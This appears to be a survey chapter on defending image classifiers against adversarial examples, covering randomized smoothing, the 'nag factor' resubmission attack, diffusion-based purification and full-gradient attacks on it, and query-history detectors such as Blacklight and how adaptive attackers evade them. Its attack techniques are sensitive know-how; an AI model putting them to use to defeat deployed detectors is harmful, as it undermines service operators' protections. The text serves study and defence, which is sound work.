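Certificates can still give a detector a guarantee at twice the certified radius. A detector that used Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier and accepted only images with a certified radius of at least 0.5 would correctly label and accept 49% of clean images. It would never accept a wrong label for those images after an L2 change below 1.0. Without the option to reject, the best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 37%.

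This detector would be slow and would raise many false alarms. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, while labeling an image from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The classifier labels 67% of clean images correctly, and the detector would reject more than a quarter of those.

### Resubmitting the same image

Randomness can also help the attacker. If a system labels an image correctly with probability $p$ each time, using fresh randomness, the chance that it is right $N$ times in a row is $p^N$. At 95% reliability, the chance of 20 correct labels in a row is 36%. An attacker can therefore keep resubmitting an image until the system makes a mistake, without knowing anything about the model or improving the image between attempts. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers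 and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

A system that uses the same noise every time always gives an image the same label, so resubmitting the image doesn't help an attacker. If the system is right on 95% of images, it is still right on 95% of them after 20 submissions of each. Lucas and colleagues compared fixed noise with fresh noise using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. As the attacker made more attempts, smoothing with fresh noise became less accurate than smoothing with fixed noise, even with the usual 100 copies per vote.

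Some published defences are so erratic that resubmitting an unaltered image is often enough to produce an error. Tramèr and colleagues found that one random classifier mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time when they submitted the same image repeatedly. At a 10% error rate, only 12% of images would be labelled correctly in all of 20 submissions. Larger votes make each answer more consistent, but rare errors still add up. Each of Cohen and colleagues' certificates has a chance of up to 0.1% of stating too large a radius, so after 1,000 submissions the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%. Limiting repeat submissions would also help, which requires monitoring users' queries.

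But fixing the noise could make a defence easier to attack, because the attacker can then prepare for it. Lucas and colleagues tested this with PGD. For smoothing, fixed and fresh noise gave the same robust accuracy once each vote used about five copies. They also tested a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses a model to shift it slightly towards a typical image. The fixed and fresh versions of this defence were also almost equally robust. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining predictions for nearby versions of the image, or from cleaning the image up, and that defenders should avoid randomness where they can.

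A smoothed system that follows this advice loses its certificate if the attacker knows the fixed noise, because the proof assumes noise that the attacker can't predict. The system's measured robustness hardly changed in these tests, but they used only one kind of attack, whereas the proof would have covered all kinds.

Fixed noise also makes a defence easier to test. Lucas and colleagues compared PGD with a search over a regular grid along a few directions around each image. On a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, the grid search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network the figures were 98% and 92%. The gap on the defended network is a sign of gradient masking, and random outputs would have made it much harder to see.

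### Purifying images with diffusion models

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. DiffPure, published in 2022, uses one to clean an image before classification. It adds enough noise to mask a small perturbation, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier, which doesn't need retraining. Because the noise is random, each run produces a slightly different image, and the defender can purify the same input many times and combine the predictions.

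DiffPure's developers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. According to Liu and Wei (*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, 2025), two later tests with stronger attacks put it at 46.84% and 45.83%. Robust accuracy was 16.8% in another test, where the randomness was fixed and known to the attacker. Lucas and colleagues had earlier reported that 67% of images were still classified correctly with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise, and concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness didn't depend on randomness. The later figures suggest their attack was too weak to support that conclusion.

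Liu and Wei also found that purification moves a perturbed image further from the clean one, rather than back towards it as the natural explanation of how purification works would suggest. In one test on CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance between the perturbed and clean images was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after. Most of that movement was random. The choice of noise affected the purified image about 170 times as much as the choice of starting point within the attacker's budget.

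With the noise held fixed, however, purification moved nearby images closer together, shrinking a neighbourhood with an L2 radius of 1.00 to one of 0.24. An attacker's change therefore alters the classifier's input less. Liu and Wei argue that the real robustness comes from this compression, and that the rest of the apparent robustness comes from randomness misdirecting the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also finds that purification tends to smooth perturbations out and rarely restores the network's original response.

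Researchers disagree about whether robustness from randomness should count. A defender can legitimately keep fresh noise secret, so 16.8% is too pessimistic an estimate of robustness against an attacker who gets one attempt. But the estimates around 46% depend on how well researchers can search through the noise, and a better search could lower them.

That search takes an unusual amount of computation because an exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. A common shortcut treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. This works well against blurring or compression but poorly against diffusion models, which alter even clean images substantially. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows how misleading an approximate gradient can be. Its first attack approximated the purifier with another network and left an accuracy of 69%. A small second test with a different attack cut the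 average accuracy to 19.9%, and took two days on two high-end processors.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, still describes DiffPure as the standard diffusion-based defence for images, but reports that attacks through the full chain of denoising steps can break it. No published adaptive attack had broken the two main versions for text, which the survey treats as a research gap rather than evidence that they are secure. Among new image defences, *NADD* (2026) reports robust accuracy on only 512 images because adaptive attacks require so much computation, leaving a standard error of about two points. *PurSAMERE* (2026) comes close to following Lucas and colleagues' advice by testing a deterministic purifier against an attacker who knows the random seed, although that attack still uses approximate gradients. Diffusion models can also clean the noisy copies used in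 randomised smoothing, which gives a certificate that doesn't depend on the strength of any attack.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, made exact gradients practical by recomputing the intermediate images when needed instead of storing them all at once. The table gives the accuracy they measured on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when the system purifies each image once and when it averages the classifier's output over 50 purified copies. DiffAttack is an earlier attack that uses a substitute objective.

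| Purifier and attack | Clean, 1 copy | Clean, 50 copies | Attacked, 1 copy | Attacked, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion, DiffAttack | 89.0% | 93.3% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Continuous diffusion, exact gradients | 89.0% | 93.3% | 45.7% | 42.8% |
| Discrete diffusion, DiffAttack | 85.7% | 89.8% | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| Discrete diffusion, exact gradients | 85.7% | 92.9% | 40.2% | 35.3% |
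| Energy-based model, exact gradients | 72.2% | 85.7% | 7.8% | 6.1% |

Averaging 50 copies made every system more accurate on clean images, where most runs were right and the errors were mainly random. It also helped against the weaker attack, but against the stronger one it lowered accuracy for all three purifiers, by about two to five points. These small drops are what one would expect if the attack had made most runs wrong on some images. A single run on such an image is sometimes right by chance, and averaging removes that chance.

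## Detecting an attack from its sequence of queries

A finished adversarial example may look ordinary to a detector, but the queries used to find it are often unusual. An attacker who can only submit images and read the labels has to discover which small changes move an image towards a wrong label. A single label reveals very little about this, so the attacker often submits thousands of slightly different versions of the same picture, which ordinary users rarely do.

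A defender who keeps a record of past queries can therefore check whether a user is building an adversarial example, rather than judge each image separately. Tramèr's theorem doesn't limit such a detector, because the detector only has to notice the search, even if it accepts the finished example. The total variation limit still applies, but to whole sequences of queries, so it depends on how closely an attacker's sequence can resemble an ordinary user's.

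### Comparing a new image with a user's earlier ones

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed what they believed was the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. They assume a service that requires an account and returns only a label for each image. The detector stores each user's recent queries, and if a new image is too close to them, the service cancels the account.

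Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of closeness here. Adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image brightens it slightly, but moves it by an L2 distance of $0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} = 2.77$. Chen and colleagues instead trained a similarity encoder, a small network that turns each image into 256 numbers and should give similar-looking images similar numbers. Training uses pairs of images and minimises

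$$\lVert e_i - e_p\rVert_2^2 + \max\big(0,\; m^2 - \lVert e_j - e_n\rVert_2^2\big)$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it (rotated, shifted or brightened, for example), while $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the encodings of two different images. The first term pulls $e_i$ and $e_p$ together, and the second pushes $e_j$ and $e_n$ apart until the distance between them reaches $m$, which was $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

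For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest encodings in the user's history and averages their distances. It flags an attack if the average is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set this threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived as queries in random order. Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the detector can't react until it has stored that many queries. The benefit of adding neighbours levelled off at about 50.

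The detector was tested against two attacks that aimed at a chosen label with an L∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13/255. The Boundary attack moves along the border between two labels, and NES estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but the Boundary attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while NES took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is as fast as possible for a detector that needs 50 stored images. An attacker would need a new account after each detection, so a single adversarial example would take hundreds or thousands of accounts.

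Chen and colleagues then designed attacks that disguise each query, so that the images look unrelated but the answers remain useful. The table gives results for NES with three disguises, including the number of detections when the detector compares pixels instead of encodings.

| Disguise | Attack success | Detections, encoder | Detections, pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small brightness changes | 55% | 264 | 263 |
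| Larger brightness changes | 43% | 481 | 60 |
| Changes learned by a network | 76% | 97 | 12 |

The encoder made no difference against small disguises but raised the number of detections about eightfold against larger ones. Even with the best disguise, the attacker would have lost 97 accounts. These results hold only if the encoder stays secret, because an attacker who had it could search for disguises that evade it. Each ban also reveals something about the encoder, but Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn it this way.

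### One history for all users

The defence works only if new accounts are hard to get. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) tested it against attackers who opened a new account after every ban. In one example, the detector rejected 6 queries, but the service answered the other 322, which was enough for the attack to succeed. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the success rates were between 85% and 100%, the same as with no detector.

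Li and colleagues' system, Blacklight, keeps one history for all users, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. It rejects suspicious queries without closing accounts, so an honest user loses only one answer to a false alarm. A shared history is much larger than a single account's, though, and searching it has to be fast. With a million CIFAR-10 images in the history, Chen and colleagues' detector took 12 seconds per query, while the classifier took 0.05 seconds.

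Blacklight speeds up the search by reducing each image to a short fingerprint:

1. It adds a secret random offset to each pixel value and rounds the result down to a multiple of 50.
2. It lists the values in a row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It applies a hash function to each run. This turns the run into a number that is always the same for identical runs but unrelated for runs that differ at all.
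4. It keeps the top 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint.

The system rejects an image if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any one earlier image. Rounding hides most small changes. Leaving aside the offset, values of 112 and 118 both become 100, but a change from 148 to 152 crosses a boundary. One crossing affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it changes only about 0.3 of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint. Two different photographs rarely share many runs. The system can look up matching hashes directly, so the time per query hardly depends on the size of the history. Each query took 4 to 8 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 images with a million stored fingerprints.

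Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on four datasets, with a budget of 0.05 for most of them. The table gives four of the results on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump is a faster descendant of the Boundary attack, and ECO needs no gradient estimates.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Attack queries flagged | Average queries to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using probabilities | 100% | 12,621 | 98.3% | 2 |
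| ECO | 89% | 16,887 | 99.4% | 2 |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 1,205 | 97.1% | 7 |
| Boundary | 95% | 6,082 | 64.4% | 25 |

Blacklight detected every attack on every dataset. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. A version for film reviews also stopped three attacks on text classifiers, with a false-positive rate of 0.49%.

The secret offset makes it hard for an attacker to know which changes will cross a rounding boundary. In Li and colleagues' adaptive tests, attacks succeeded up to 25% of the time without the offset and never with it. Blacklight had more trouble with larger perturbation budgets, detecting only 55% of HopSkipJump attacks at an L2 budget of 8.3 on CIFAR-10. Requiring 15 matching hashes instead of 25 raised the detection rate to 80%, but increased the false-positive rate from 0.0% to 0.74%.

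### Why catching more attacks means more false alarms

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied this trade-off mathematically. Suppose a detector converts images into features and calls two images similar if their features are within a distance $\tau$. The conversion multiplies the distance between any two images by at least $K_L$ and at most $K_U$. If the average distance between two ordinary images is $M$, Markov's inequality gives

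$$\text{FPR} \ge \Pr\Big[\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \le \frac{\tau}{K_U}\Big] \ge 1 - \frac{K_U M}{\tau}$$

A defender who wants a low false-positive rate therefore can't make $\tau$ too large. If the attacker's next query differs from an earlier one by random noise $\delta$, the detection rate satisfies

$$\text{TPR} \le \Pr\Big[\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{\tau}{K_L}\Big] \le \Pr\Big[\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\text{FPR}}\Big]$$

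This limit is loose. Since $K_U$ is at least as large as $K_L$, the limit matters only when the attacker's queries are about as far apart as two unrelated photographs. The measurements are more useful. Hooda and colleagues tested the features used by Blacklight and another detector, PIHA, on up to a million images. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and this trade-off worsened as the attacker's queries spread out.

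The theorem's false-positive rate applies to one pair of images, but a detector compares each query with every earlier query it has stored. If the comparisons were independent, keeping false alarms to 1 query in 1,000 with a million stored images would require a rate of about 1 in a billion per pair.

### The pattern of probabilities over time

Some honest users send nearly identical images. For example, a fixed security camera may photograph the same empty car park all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposes a second check to tell such a camera from an attacker.

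Their system starts with a similarity check like Blacklight's, but with coarser rounding and extra randomness. It groups similar queries into sequences. Once a sequence has 15 queries, the system takes the class predicted for the first image and tracks the classifier's probability for that class through the sequence. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift. If the queries come from a camera pointed at an unchanging scene, the probability should vary randomly around the same level.

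Lee and colleagues measure drift with the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. If $r_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ queries apart in a sequence of $n$ queries, the test computes

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

where $h$ is the largest gap considered. The test then works out how often a series of independent values would give a $Q$ at least this large. The system raises an alarm if the answer is below 2.5%. For example, take 15 queries and consider only neighbouring values. A correlation of 0.6 gives $Q = 6.6$, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time, so the system raises an alarm. A correlation of 0.2 gives $Q = 0.73$, which would happen about 39% of the time.

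The table compares this system with Blacklight on ImageNet. For each kind of sequence, it shows how many out of 100 each detector flagged. Each sequence has 50 queries. Lee and colleagues tuned one version of Blacklight for the highest overall accuracy.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
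| One image with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. When Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 7,000 clean images, the new system caught nearly all the attack queries on both datasets. Its average false-positive rates were 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for default Blacklight. But 2,000 of the clean images were camera stills, a much larger share than most services would receive, and the paper defines the false-positive rate in two incompatible ways.

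The new system reacts more slowly, after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. It also depends on benign sequences having no trend. As dusk falls or a car approaches a camera, the probabilities could drift just as they do in an attack. Even without a trend, a 2.5% cut-off will flag roughly 1 in 40 of the sequences that reach the test, so false alarms would not stay at zero for long in heavy traffic.

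### Attackers who know about the history

Lee and colleagues report that an adaptive attack could produce adversarial examples against their system only by adding conspicuous noise. They list its success rate as 0% within 50,000 queries, so they presumably didn't count the noisy images as successes. They tested two versions of the attack against the similarity check alone, using 20 images from each dataset. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

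*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) found that adaptive attackers could defeat all four of the query-history detectors tested, including Blacklight, with success rates close to 100% for the best attacks. Lee and colleagues used the same type of attack and also ran it against Blacklight for comparison. On CIFAR-10, they measured a 0% success rate for both the HopSkipJump and Boundary versions, whereas Feng and colleagues had measured 82% and 98%, respectively.

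The limit of 50,000 queries can't explain the difference, because the successful attacks in 2023 needed only about 1,600 and 3,300 queries on average. A different perturbation budget might explain part of it, but the 2026 attack was probably weaker. If it couldn't defeat a detector that others had already defeated, its failure against the new system on CIFAR-10 is very weak evidence that the system is robust. The ImageNet results are better evidence, because the attack defeated Blacklight on 35% and 55% of images there and the new system on none.

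An attacker who knew about the probability check would try to avoid a visible trend, but Lee and colleagues did not test such an attack. They found a simpler way to evade Blacklight, which worked even when it used the secret offset that had stopped every attack in Li and colleagues' tests.

Other detectors look for more complicated patterns. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) builds a graph of how queries relate to each other and reports more robust detection than Blacklight and PIHA, including against adaptive versions of six attacks. *Mind the Gap*, presented in 2025, learns patterns in how an attacker updates each query. Developers' own tests against adaptive attacks have often been too weak, so these results need to be checked with independent attacks before anyone relies on them.

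### Attacks that leave little or no history

In a transfer attack, the defended service receives only a single query, so its query history contains nothing suspicious, and no better measure of similarity can fix this. The same applies if the attacker obtains the model itself and does the whole search offline.

Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples made on several other models. On CIFAR-10, this training cut the success rate of a transferred FGSM attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but nearly doubled the error rate on clean images, from 7.8% to 14.6%. A defender who uses the detector therefore still needs a more robust classifier, and has to accept more errors on clean images.

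An attacker who wants any mistake, on any image, doesn't need a search either, because a classifier that is right 92% of the time mislabels about one in 13 ordinary images.

Patient attackers are less of a problem if the detector catches nearly every query. The Blacklight paper suggests clearing the query history every day or two because storage is finite. An attacker could stop after each rejection and continue after the next reset, but at one reset a day, the fastest attack tested would have taken 1,092 days. This estimate assumes that the attacker does nothing to make the queries less similar.

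### Storage, false alarms and privacy

Storing the query history costs little. Chen and colleagues calculated that a user sending 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which would cost $0.14 a month to store at 2019 prices. Blacklight needs about 2 gigabytes per million queries, so a service that handled 300 million images a day, the figure Li and colleagues quote for Facebook, would need about 600 gigabytes for a day's history. Lee and colleagues' system used about 25 megabytes in tests with sequences of about 30,000 queries, partly because it discards older queries.

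False alarms are harder to accept. Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet images. At that rate, a service that receives 300 million images a day would reject 1.1 million honest queries each day, and the rate would probably rise because each image would have more stored images to match. A false alarm is more serious if the service responds by closing the account. At Chen and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest user would have about an even chance of losing the account within 700 images, if false alarms were independent.

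The false-positive rate also depends on what honest users send. Li and colleagues downloaded 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search terms, and Blacklight flagged between 0.03% and 1.01% of them, depending on the term. It flagged 1.74% of frames from videos of celebrities. Both tests left out exact duplicates, of which Flickr had about 1,000 per search term. A service could return its earlier answer when it receives a duplicate. That would tell an attacker nothing new, and would also stop anyone from resubmitting an image to a randomised classifier until it made a mistake.

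Keeping a history of queries also creates a privacy risk. Storing encodings or hashes avoids keeping the images themselves, but the service's rejections can still leak information from a shared history. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that when a filter pools queries from different users, an attacker can learn about other people's private queries by sending chosen inputs. For example, if the service rejects an image the attacker has never sent before, someone else may have recently submitted almost the same one. Keeping a separate history for each account would prevent this leak, but an attacker could again escape detection by opening more accounts.
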